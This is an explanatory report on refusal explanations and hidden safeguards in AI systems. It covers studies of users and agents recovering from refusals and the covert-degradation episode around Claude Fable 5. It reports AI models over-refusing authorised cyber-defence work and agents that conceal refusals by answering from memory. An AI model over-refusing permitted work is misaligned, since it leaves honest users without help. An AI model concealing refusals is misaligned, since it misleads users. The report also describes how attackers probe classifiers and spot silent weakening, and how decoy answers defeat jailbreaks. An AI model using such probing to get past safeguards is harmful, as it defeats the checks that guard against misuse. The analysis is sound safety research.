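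Frequent refusals may cancel the benefit of explaining them. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people the answers to 18 factual questions. Each participant saw zero, two or four refusals, with or without a reason. With two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. With four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant.

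The system in that study refused because it lacked knowledge, not for safety. It said either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that the information it found was conflicting, and neither reason gives users anything to change in their request. A safety refusal that names the offending part of a request might still be useful the fourth time a user sees one, so the result may not apply to safety refusals. If it does, the people who are refused most often would appreciate explanations least.

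Nahar and colleagues also found that participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, whether or not the refusals gave reasons, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of what a user has gained.

### Whether users finish the task

Recovery is a better measure, but there is much less evidence about it. None of the satisfaction studies above followed an honest user from a safety refusal to a finished task. The closest evidence on people comes from records of what they did when a chatbot said it lacked an ability.

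In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates. One student asked ChatGPT to answer the interview question "why are you qualified" for a job in a residential building. It replied that a language model has no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question and got an outline, then a sample answer. Another student asked ChatGPT to compare two pages of a colouring book. It said it couldn't see the images, and the student insulted it and left.

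Both students received a true reason. It helped the job applicant because it suggested an easy change to the request, while the other student would have had to describe two pictures in words. Across the whole group, students tended to use the assistant less after weeks with more of these stated limitations. With 36 students and no controlled comparison, that pattern doesn't show that the refusals caused the lighter use.

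A clear refusal may also stop people from repeating a request that can't succeed. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined programming conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that couldn't open web pages. Users often sent it links. When it said that it couldn't open them, some users pasted in the text and carried on. But only about a quarter of the conversations about web access contained an explicit correction, and in some others the chatbot responded as if it had read the page.

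Of the 144 users who expected web access, 26 made the same mistake in at least one other conversation. None of the 62 who asked for a picture or other non-text output did. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a missing picture is obvious, whereas a made-up summary can hide the failure. They also point out that people whose requests visibly failed may have stopped using the chatbot, which would produce the same pattern.

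When a refusal gives no useful reason, people fall back on general tactics. According to *Analyzing and Simulating User Utterance Reformulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2022), persistent users of a recommendation chatbot typically rephrased a failed request, then simplified it, then gave up. Simplifying could hurt the hotel administrator, who might cut the sentence saying that the hotel owns the server and keep the request for an exploit.

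A long conversation after a refusal does not prove recovery either. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), users reported that 30% of their conversations with follow-up prompts had failed, compared with 12% of those without. A conversation could also look successful in the logs when the user knew that the answer was unreliable.

The most direct tests of recovery used AI agents. In FORK, learned explanations helped agents finish many more legitimate tasks. In the LEANGUARD experiment by Sankar and colleagues, agents recovered more of their rejected actions when the denial came with a hint. They also wasted less effort, with blocked calls falling from 983 to 719. Even with hints, the agents never completed about nine in ten of the rejected actions. Some of those actions broke a rule that no rewording could satisfy, so leaving them incomplete wasn't necessarily a failure.

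### The cyber defenders

The problem is worst in security work, because defenders have to describe attacks to stop them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, even though all of them came from defenders in an authorised event.

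The models most often refused the work that mattered most. They refused 43.8% of requests to secure a system's settings and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but none of the requests to examine logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests.

These rates come from 2024 models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B), and current ones may behave differently. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals with a program that searched for typical phrases. On a sample of 200 replies, it labelled 50% as refusals, while human readers labelled 35%. The 2.72-fold difference compares different requests, so some of it may reflect harder or riskier tasks rather than the words themselves.

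The students often tried to avoid refusals by saying that they had permission, but this seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the blue team (the defenders), the competition or other signs of authority, compared with 11.6% of the rest. They refused half of the requests that contained both a claim of authority and attack vocabulary, but the published rates imply that this group included only about ten conversations, so that figure means little.

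Campbell and colleagues then removed the claims of authority from refused requests, and the refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if they retried only the refused requests, the rate could not have risen, and some requests might have succeeded on a second try without any changes. A fair test would also have retried the original wording. Still, nothing in the result suggests that claiming authority helps.

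Whether a reason would have helped these students depends on why the model refused.

| Cause of the refusal | What an accurate reason could tell the defender | What might get the task done |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase that resembles an attack | Which phrase to change | Rewording the request |
| A claim of authority that looks like a trick | That the system can't check the claim | Leaving the claim out, or proving it elsewhere |
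| A rule against the task itself | That no wording will work | Approved access, another tool or a colleague |

The reason leads straight to recovery only in the first row. In the second, it could keep a defender from adding more credentials that make matters worse. In the third, it helps the defender stop sooner, which can matter a great deal during a live attack. Similarly, a student who would have spent 20 minutes rewording a request that could never succeed saves that time if told immediately that no wording will help, even though the request is still refused.

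The explanations in the same table also differ in how much they help an attacker. If the system names the offending phrase, a thief can use that as easily as a defender can, but a thief learns little of use from hearing that the system can't check who is asking. The explanations that best help honest users recover from a refusal are therefore often the riskiest to give, while those that tell people to stop or go elsewhere are fairly safe.

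### Proving who is asking

An explanation cannot fix a rule that ignores authorisation. Campbell and colleagues point out that authority in real security work is explicit, role-based and open to audit, and argue that models should be able to take it into account. In verified-access programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak, the provider does this outside the conversation by checking who users are and what they are allowed to do, then applying looser limits to those it approves.

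This remedy suits people who need it often. Suppose an application takes three hours and each false refusal wastes 15 minutes. The applicant recovers that time once approval has prevented 12 false refusals. A security company might reach that number in a week, whereas the hotel administrator, who has one plug-in to test, never would. A student team in a competition that lasts a few days may need help before the provider answers.

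Besides losing time, applicants may have to hand over identity documents, name their clients or accept closer monitoring. Freelancers, hobbyists and people in countries where the provider can't easily check documents may fail to qualify, however honest they are. If approval depends on an employer's contract, someone who changes jobs may have to apply again.

Approving a user doesn't show what each request is for either. An approved tester can still aim a script at someone else's server, and a criminal who steals an approved account gets its looser limits. Providers would probably keep some safeguards for approved users, so those users would still get refusals and want reasons for them.

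Explanations and verified access work best together. A professional who is told that a request needs approved access knows that rewording it won't help and that they can seek approval instead.

### Evidence from content moderation

Social media companies have explained their decisions to users for much longer than AI companies have. In *"Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?"* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 people a few hours after Reddit moderators had removed their posts. More than a third didn't understand why. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to see the removal as fair and to consider posting again.

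*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) studied behaviour instead of opinions. In a sample of 32 million Reddit posts, explaining removals was associated with lower odds that the same users' later posts would be removed. Explanations from bots did about as well as those from human moderators. This matters for AI providers, who could never have people write reasons for every refusal.

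This is some of the best evidence that explanations teach people rules, but it is observational. Moderators may have chosen to explain removals to users who already seemed willing to learn. The outcome also differs from recovery, since a user can avoid future removals by posting safer things without ever publishing the original post. And unlike an attacker who learns a classifier's rules, a Reddit user who learns the rules is usually doing what the moderators want.

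Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires hosting services to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove or restrict content or suspend an account for breaking the law or the service's terms. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the law or contract term at issue, and how to challenge the decision. Lawmakers wrote this requirement for posts and accounts, and it is unclear whether it would apply to a chatbot that declines to write something.

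The duty doesn't apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which mostly means spam. The exception depends on behavior rather than subject, so a person who posts once about a sensitive subject still gets reasons, while a spammer with a thousand fake accounts doesn't. An AI provider could draw a similar line by explaining refusals by default and stopping when an account starts to send variations in bulk. That would deal with the ten persistent attackers in the opening example. It wouldn't stop a patient thief who sends five requests a day, and it would sometimes catch a developer whose program resends a failed request by mistake.

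The Act also ties reasons to appeals, because users can hardly contest a decision they don't understand. Refusal explanations could also help users appeal if the provider reviewed complaints, and users' reports of false refusals can help the provider correct a classifier. An explanation informs honest users but doesn't solve their problem if they can't reach a person or get the refusal corrected.

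### When the reason is wrong

All these benefits depend on the reason being accurate. Suppose a request contains five suspicious phrases, one of which caused the refusal, and an honest user will make three more attempts before giving up. A user who changes one phrase at a time without guidance succeeds 60% of the time.

If the refusal names a phrase, a sceptical user rewords that one first and, if that fails, spends the other two attempts on the remaining four phrases. When the reason is right 90% of the time, this user succeeds 95% of the time. Even if the refusal names a phrase at random, this user does no worse than with no explanation. A trusting user who spends all three attempts rewording the named phrase succeeds only as often as the reason is right, so an explanation that is right less than 60% of the time leaves that user worse off than no explanation.

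A refusal may not be caused by any single phrase. When Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which requests the models would refuse, attack words and claims of authority predicted little better than chance, while a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning worked well. If the model attributed its refusal to the word "exploit", the defender could easily replace the word, but the model might still refuse because the request would mean the same thing.

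Bad advice can waste a user's effort even when the refusal is correct. In one conversation that O'Brien and colleagues describe, a user gave a chatbot links to two data files and asked it to compare them. The chatbot told the user to attach the files instead, but when the user asked how, it said it couldn't accept uploads. A bare "I can't read those files" would have saved the user a step.

A provider can reduce this risk by saying only what it knows, such as the classifier's category. A message like "This request resembled prohibited security work" is less useful than one that names a phrase, but it is less likely to lead the user to reword the wrong phrase.

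### When an agent reads the refusal

The user's AI agent is increasingly the first to read a refusal. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals are especially harmful to autonomous defenders because an agent can't reword and retry. The LEANGUARD and FORK results show that this claim is too strong, because agents recover from some refusals when the message helps them. But they can take a message very literally.

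Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested this with ordinary errors. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to outside tools. Five OpenAI models worked on tasks in which one tool call failed, and Xu and Wu changed only the error text. The table shows how often the agents finished the task.

| Problem | "Operation failed" | True cause | Cause and a step the agent can't take | Cause and the exact call to make |
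|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the wrong format | 83% | 79% | 81% | 82% |
| Expired login | 61% | 82% | 45% | 84% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Rate limit | 59% | 5% | 8% | 88% |

The message hardly mattered when the agent could see the mistake in its own call, but it mattered a great deal when the problem was elsewhere. When the message told agents to run a terminal command, though they had no terminal, recovery from an expired login fell from 82% to 45%. For GPT-6 Astra, it fell from 75% to 6%. The agents had a login tool that would have solved the problem, but many stopped or passed the job to the user.

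Giving the true reason could also do harm. Agents that saw only "Operation failed" often repeated the call and succeeded, while those told about the rate limit usually gave up. The test overstates this harm because an immediate retry always worked in it, whereas a real service might have rejected one.

A safety refusal is most like the case of the missing permission, where giving the cause alone didn't help. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (2026) similarly found that adding a code for the cause of an error didn't help either of the two models tested, while naming the right action led to many more correct choices. The policy category that Anthropic returns with a refusal is such a code. A developer could add the missing instruction, for example by telling the agent to report a `cyber` refusal to the user and carry on with the rest of the task.

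A refusal explanation should often tell an agent to stop. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) classes a permission denial as an error the agent can't fix, so the agent should stop calling the tool and tell the user. In Xu and Wu's test, the agents could restore the missing permission by logging in again, but an agent usually has no legitimate way to grant itself an exception to a safeguard. If it keeps rewording a refused request, its attempts look like probing to the provider, which might close an honest user's account.

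Some agents don't tell the user about a refusal at all. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, gave agents a search tool that refused when its index held no answer. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Qwen model admitted they didn't know in 70% of cases after a bare refusal, 76% after a short explanation, and 89% when the message also suggested trying a different query or answering "unknown". Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory regardless of the message, and were sometimes right. An explanation can't help users who never see it, so developers who want users to know about a refusal should display it themselves rather than rely on the agent.

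## Hiding the refusal itself

In June 2026 Anthropic released a model that could weaken its answers on one subject without telling the user. After heavy criticism, the company announced the next day that it would stop doing this.

### The Claude Fable 5 episode

On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model it considered too risky to release without extra safeguards. Its announcement described classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

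Anthropic left a fourth safeguard out of the announcement and described it only in the model's 319-page system card. It covered requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing chips for them. According to the original passage, reproduced in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness in ways the user could not see. The methods included changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations while it worked, and adding a small trained component that altered its behaviour. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

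Anthropic said it worried that Fable would speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but that ban mainly restrains people who honor their agreements.

The criticism began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes researchers with different objections. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. Telling users about the safeguard would address much of Lambert's complaint but none of Howard's. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed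 the later change but wrote that he would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

Anthropic backed down late on June 10, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Requests flagged as frontier development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cyber and biology requests already did, and flagged API requests would return a reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised on June 11, describes the new behaviour.

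The visible version had barely started when Fable 5 became unavailable. The US government placed export controls on the model on June 12. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone until July 1 because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

### Why a hidden safeguard could be narrower

Anthropic explained its original choice in a thread on X, which frb1 reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. It said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly "with very few false positives". It called the choice to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, but it did not withdraw the reasoning. It warned that making the safeguard visible would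 mean more false positives while it improved the classifier.

The link between visibility and false refusals comes from what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only those. The better attackers are at finding the boundary, the wider the margin has to be, and the more requests from honest users it blocks.

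Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, and every prohibited request scores at least 80 when written plainly. Attackers learn by probing a visible safeguard to reword their requests and lower the score by up to 20 points, but they can lower it by only up to 5 if the safeguard is hidden. To catch every prohibited request, the provider must flag everything that scores 60 or more if the safeguard is visible, but only 75 or more if it is hidden. If 1,000 honest requests score at least 60 but below 75, and another 200 score 75 or more, the visible safeguard flags 1,200 honest requests and the hidden one flags 200.

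In this example, secrecy gives 1,000 honest users a full-strength answer they would otherwise have lost. They will never know they benefited, so they are unlikely to speak up for the policy.

The other 200 are worse off because they trust weakened answers. Suppose a visible false refusal makes a user lose ten minutes to a weaker answer or a different model. Honest users then lose 200 hours in total to the visible safeguard. They lose just as much to the hidden one if each of the 200 loses an hour to a weakened answer, and someone who builds a training run on bad advice could easily lose more. Secrecy therefore benefits honest users as a group only if it makes the safeguard much narrower or if the weakened answers do little damage.

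### What Anthropic measured

A proper test of the trade-off would run a hidden and a visible safeguard against the same prohibited work, and compare how often each caught honest requests and how often attackers got past it. Anthropic has published several separate figures, but no such comparison.

| Date in 2026 | Safeguard | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Hidden, frontier development | An estimated 0.03% of traffic affected |
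| June 9 | Visible, other subjects | Fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions |
| June 11 | Visible, frontier development | More false positives expected; no figure |
| June 30 | Visible, cyber | One reported bypass blocked in over 99% of cases; more harmless requests flagged |
| August 7 | Visible, biology | About 85% fewer fallbacks in testing |
| September | Visible, frontier development | Few false positives; no figure |

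The first two rows count different things, so they don't show how hidden and visible safeguards compare. One is a share of traffic and the other a share of sessions, and far more people ask about biology or security than about building frontier models. The 0.03% also includes requests that Anthropic meant to catch, so mistaken flags are at most 0.03% of all traffic. The figure doesn't show what share of the flagged requests were legitimate, and it would be the same if half of them were.

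Anthropic's revised system card gives no traffic estimate for the visible replacement, so readers can't tell how much wider the safeguard became.

The September entry, from Anthropic's billing rules, is the closest thing to a result, and it counts against the idea that a visible safeguard must stay broad. Three months after the reversal, Anthropic considered the visible classifier accurate enough to bill people for triggering it. The entry gives no figure beyond "few", so the visible classifier might still catch more honest requests than the hidden version did.

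Anthropic took another approach to launching quickly with its biology safeguard. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic knowingly blocked almost all biology queries at first, told users when it did so, and narrowed the classifier over the following weeks. The early version was so broad that when a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" on June 10, the query was downgraded to another model. By August, the rewritten classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model. So the extra false refusals that come with a visible safeguard may be partly temporary. Anthropic could have treated frontier development the same way, though this would have meant several frustrating weeks for people doing ordinary machine-learning research.

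Later cyber figures are harder to interpret. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1. But the newer model is also allowed to search for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them, so some of the drop must come from the looser policy rather than from more accurate interventions.

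There is even less evidence about circumvention. Anthropic has not reported how often anyone got past the frontier-development safeguard, hidden or visible. For cyber, it reported that Amazon researchers got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated one. Weaker models could do the same, so the bypass seems to have reached only the safety margin. Anthropic responded by training a classifier that also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. This fits its claim that keeping a visible safeguard robust burdens honest users, but it doesn't show that visibility caused the bypass, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers used the fallback notices.

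The general claim that attackers can exploit a visible flag has better support. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, an automated search from AISI that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. The search's only feedback was whether the classifiers flagged each prompt, and a hidden safeguard would remove that feedback.

The same essay asks why, if silence is so much more robust, Anthropic didn't use it for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which seem more dangerous. One possible answer is that silence does more damage when a safeguard is broad. Hiding a fallback that affects up to 5% of sessions would have misled very many honest people. Anthropic had also spent longer on those classifiers, and it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards in the month before launch, so it needed a quick substitute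 less.

### Errors that nobody can report

People whom a safeguard stops by mistake can complain only if they know it acted. Anthropic's thread listed three ways to do so: a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down on the fallback in its apps, and an appeal form for API requests. Anthropic said it would use the reports to tune the classifiers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that earlier complaints had made Anthropic's classifiers more precise, and that hiding the safeguards would remove both this information and much of the pressure to improve.

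One comment on the essay shows how easily a mistake could go unnoticed. After the reversal, a user was checking possibly faulty mathematics in a machine-learning paper when Fable handed the work to Opus 4.8. The user said the work was good and that they knew about the switch only from the notice. Someone who can't tell Opus from Fable by reading the answer would probably not have spotted a slightly weakened Fable either, although this case wasn't itself hidden weakening, because the answer came from a different, openly named model.

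Anthropic can also find mistakes without user complaints. It keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to identify false positives, and reviewers could read a sample of flagged requests. That would work for an obvious mistake, such as flagging "What is protein?" It would work less well for a university group's request for help with distributed training, which may be worded just like a competitor's. The group could explain its purpose, but only if it knew it had been refused.

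Attackers can also click thumbs-down, so a provider that loosened its classifier whenever enough people complained would be letting attackers train it. The provider has to check user reports, and they may be most useful where the mistake is obvious. It is unclear how much they have helped so far. Anthropic attributes the narrower biology classifier to rewritten rules, expert advice and new training data. It asks users to keep sending feedback but doesn't say what their reports contributed.

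Hiding refusals would also let a company expand a safeguard without outsiders noticing. If Anthropic had extended the hidden version from 0.03% of traffic to 0.3%, users might have felt that the model had got worse, but they could not have known whether the cause was a wider safeguard or an ordinary decline in quality.

### Evaluators and everyone else

Independent testers need to know which model answered. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how they dealt with Fable's visible safeguards. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th. Both scores are useful, since the first shows what users will get with fallback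 turned on and the second shows what happens without it.

Agents' Last Exam, which sets AI agents long tasks, also separated the tasks that Fable handled alone from those where its safeguards brought in Opus. Fable passed 22.8% of the first group and 17.6% of the second. The testers had to search a separate log for the switches to Opus, because Claude Code didn't record them in the answers. Silent degradation would have left no such log, so an outsider couldn't have told whether a low score meant that Fable was bad at the task or that Anthropic had weakened it.

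Anthropic could still have made the comparison, because it can run the model with and without safeguards. In its system card, the unrestricted version scores 88.0% on Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks, and Fable scores 84.3%, with 20.9% of its trials falling back to Opus 4.8. If the safeguard had been hidden, outside testers could not have checked such figures.

This problem is worse for researchers who use the model as a tool. If Fable helps someone implement a new training method and the method fails, either the idea or the code may be bad. Secretly weakening the model's help adds another possible cause that the researcher can't check, and they could abandon a useful idea as a result.

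This uncertainty affects even people whose requests never trigger a safeguard. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the author's friends in safety research could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, which made them very reluctant to use Fable at all. In the earlier example, suppose honest people send 20,000 requests in the same field and spend one extra minute checking each answer because it might be deliberately weak. That adds up to 333 hours, more than the 200 hours lost to all the visible false refusals. With a narrower safeguard, a larger share of this checking is wasted.

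Lambert was blunter, writing in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He praised Anthropic's quick change but said it did not fully repair the broken trust. No published figures show how many users felt the same way or stopped using the model, so the extent of the damage is unknown. Much of the evidence comes from people who were angry enough to post.

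### Whether an attacker would notice

Silent degradation resembles a version of Swire's pit that people can fall into without realising. Its success depends on how well attackers can recognise a weakened answer, which commenters on the essay disagreed about.

One commenter thought a hidden refusal would be easy to detect. An attacker could send a few hundred plainly prohibited requests to learn what weakened work looks like, then try jailbreaks and treat any answer that is no better as a refusal. A rival laboratory could also test the model on a problem with a measurable result, where its own staff had already beaten the best published score. Another commenter replied that someone who has never seen the model's full-strength work may not know what to look for, especially if the model is only occasionally brilliant even at full strength.

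To illustrate the second commenter's point, suppose the full-strength model solves a hard problem 20% of the time and the weakened one never does. An attacker testing a new wording learns little from one failure, because the full-strength model also fails 80% of the time. It has less than a 5% chance of failing 14 times in a row, so the attacker needs 14 straight failures to be reasonably sure that the wording didn't work. With a visible refusal, the attacker would have known after one attempt. If the weakened model still solves the problem 10% of the time, the attacker needs about 70 attempts per wording to distinguish the two models with reasonable confidence. Hiding the refusal can therefore make probing take many times more attempts, which gives the provider more chances to notice someone sending the same prompt repeatedly.

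Honest users who suspect something is wrong would need just as many attempts, and few will make 70. Those who try may also look suspicious. One commenter pointed out that a legitimate user who wants the model's best work might run the same request many times and keep the best answer, which is also what an attacker collecting examples would do.

Silent degradation gives the most protection when an answer is hard to check, and this matters more than how clever the attacker is. The thief in the hotel example can run the script on a test server and find out within a minute that it doesn't work. A developer who gets slightly bad advice on training a large model may need weeks of computing time to discover it. A mistaken flag also does an honest user the most harm in cases like the developer's.

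Weakening a model can also leave traces. Anthropic says in its system card that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. A user who saw those might well have guessed that something was interfering. By disclosing the policy, even on page 13 of a very long document, Anthropic also gave every serious competitor a reason to look for it.

### Decoy answers

A provider can go further and make attackers think they have succeeded. In October 2025, Zhao, Peng and colleagues tested this in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, with a system called ProAct. Many automated attacks use a second model to classify each reply, and they stop once a reply is classified as harmful. ProAct gives the attacker a decoy that looks like a successful jailbreak but contains nothing harmful. The second model classifies the decoy as harmful, so the attack stops early with a useless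 answer.

The decoys reduced attack success rates by up to 92%. Combined with other defences, they cut the success rate of the latest attacks to 0%. This is good evidence that false feedback, unlike a bare refusal, can mislead an attacker who relies on software to recognise success.

However, the 92% is the best case, and the method depends on the attacker believing the judge. Someone who runs the code, or knows enough chemistry to see that a recipe is nonsense, can reject the decoy and keep trying. Attackers who know that a provider uses decoys can also build a stricter judge, and the provider would then need more convincing decoys.

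Decoys are also riskier for honest users than the weakening Anthropic tried, which still left Fable attempting the task. If the provider mistook the hotel administrator for an attacker, a convincing decoy script could persuade the manager that the server was safe. ProAct's success rate against attackers doesn't measure this harm. Before using decoys widely, a provider would therefore need to know how often it sends them to honest users.

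### The price of opacity

Secrecy can also make a provider's own decisions worse. This idea comes from strategic classification, the study of decisions about people who change what they present in order to get the result they want. A loan applicant might close a credit card because the bank seems to prefer it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied what happens when the applicants don't know the bank's rule and have to estimate it from earlier decisions about other people. They defined the price of opacity as

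error rate when people must guess the rule − error rate when they know it.

A positive price means that the decision-maker makes more mistakes by keeping the rule secret.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for verified access to an AI system's security features. The provider gives points for evidence such as certificates and letters from employers. At first, 100 applicants have each score from 1 to 10, and the genuine professionals are those with 5 or more. With some effort, anyone can collect up to 2 more points. The provider expects this, so it sets the pass mark at 7.

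| Points at the start | Applicants | If the provider publishes the pass mark | If it is secret and everyone guesses 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 200 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 3 or 4 | 200 | Cannot reach 7; rejected | Collect evidence to reach 5; rejected anyway |
| 5 or 6 | 200 | Collect evidence to reach 7; approved | Think they have enough; rejected |
| 7 to 10 | 400 | Approved | Approved |

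The provider makes no mistakes when it publishes the pass mark, but keeping it secret leads it to reject 200 genuine professionals, raising its error rate by 20 percentage points. Those professionals lose access, the provider loses customers it wanted, and 200 unqualified people waste time collecting evidence.

Secrecy can also help. Suppose the provider had set the pass mark at 5 and made no allowance for extra evidence. If it published that mark, the 200 people who started with 3 or 4 points would collect what they needed and get in. If it kept the mark secret and everyone guessed 9, those 200 wouldn't try, and the provider would again make no mistakes. Ghalme and colleagues therefore give conditions under which opacity is harmful, rather than claiming it always is. Their measure also counts every mistake equally, whereas a provider worried about biological weapons might be willing to turn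 away 200 professionals to keep out one attacker.

In both versions of the example, the applicants learn that the provider rejected them. A professional who started with 5 points could gather two more and apply again. If the provider instead gave that person an account that looked approved but returned weaker answers, they would have no reason to reapply.

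## How to measure who benefits

No experiment so far has changed only the wording of a chatbot's refusals and then followed both human attackers and honest users. Man and colleagues came closest with FORK, but they used AI agents instead of people. Researchers could run such an experiment with existing methods, though it would need far more people than most trials of AI systems have had.

### A hotel with invented locks

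Suppose researchers build a simulated hotel whose door locks use an invented command language, so nothing participants learn would open a real door. They give an AI model the manual and add a classifier that blocks requests for commands to open an occupied room. Attackers have to obtain a sequence of commands that opens an occupied room, while honest participants have to obtain one that tests the lock of an empty room under repair. The two tasks use many of the same words, like the matched tasks in FORK, so the classifier will sometimes refuse honest participants by mistake. A program runs each sequence in the simulated hotel to check which doors open.

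When people join, the researchers assign them at random to one kind of message, which they get with every refusal:

- a bare refusal
- the policy area ("This request concerns room security")
- the specific element ("I can't give the command that overrides a guest's key")
- a suggested alternative ("I can give commands for rooms marked as under repair")

The classifier treats identical requests the same way in every group. People who read different messages will then send different requests, which is the effect the researchers want to measure. Each person gets the same kind of refusal message throughout, because someone who has read a specific explanation can't forget it before getting a bare refusal.

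A fifth group could get a message as long and polite as an explanation but with no information. If that group also succeeded more often than the bare-refusal group, part of the effect would come from encouragement to try again.

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) describes an online game in which players try to make a model reveal a password. Over about five weeks in 2024, 15,448 people sent 279,675 prompts. The researchers randomly assigned defences, not refusal messages, but the game has two features worth copying in a study of refusal explanations. The password is harmless, and a player who enters the right one has clearly succeeded.

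Most tests of safeguards rely on a judge, often another model, to decide whether an answer was harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how a judge's errors can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In its example, attacks on each system succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Refusal messages could cause the same problem if a judge mistook a detailed explanation for partial compliance. The simulated hotel avoids this problem because a door either opens or stays shut, so no judge is needed.

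People may behave differently in a harmless stand-in because nothing is at stake. A real thief might stop after one refusal for fear of the police, while a player might keep trying for fun. An invented rule may also be easier to explain than the boundary of a real classifier. The researchers could check for both problems by repeating the experiment with a commercial classifier on a subject where a successful attack would do little damage.

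### Separating the classifier's refusals from the model's

The model behind the classifier may also refuse requests in its own words. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the two kinds of refusal separately for one text classifier in front of two open-weight models. The attackers had disguised their requests, for example as computer code. The classifier blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 requests, and the models refused another 34 to 44 that it had let through. The classifier therefore produced only 41–45% of the refusals. Its share fell to 0% when the attacker put the text in an image, which the classifier couldn't read. It rose to 99% when the researchers showed the classifier the plain request behind the disguise, which no real classifier would see.

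If the hotel experiment had a similar split, the model would produce more than half of the refusals in the bare-refusal group, and many would probably include a reason. The researchers would then be comparing explained refusals with a mixture of bare and explained ones, and would underestimate the difference. They could prevent this by replacing the model's own refusals with the assigned message. Zhang and colleagues identified the classifier's blocks by its fixed refusal text. In the hotel experiment the text varies, so the system should record the source of each refusal instead.

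Testing a small group of attackers without the classifier would show how many can do the task at all. If only 30% can turn freely given help into a working sequence, an attack success rate of 25% means the classifier is stopping few of the attackers who could succeed without it.

### Who takes part

The experiment needs novices, skilled testers and automated attackers. With four main messages, that makes 12 groups of attackers, and the honest participants make up another four. The researchers should test people's skill first, then assign messages at random within each skill level. Otherwise one group could get more experts by chance.

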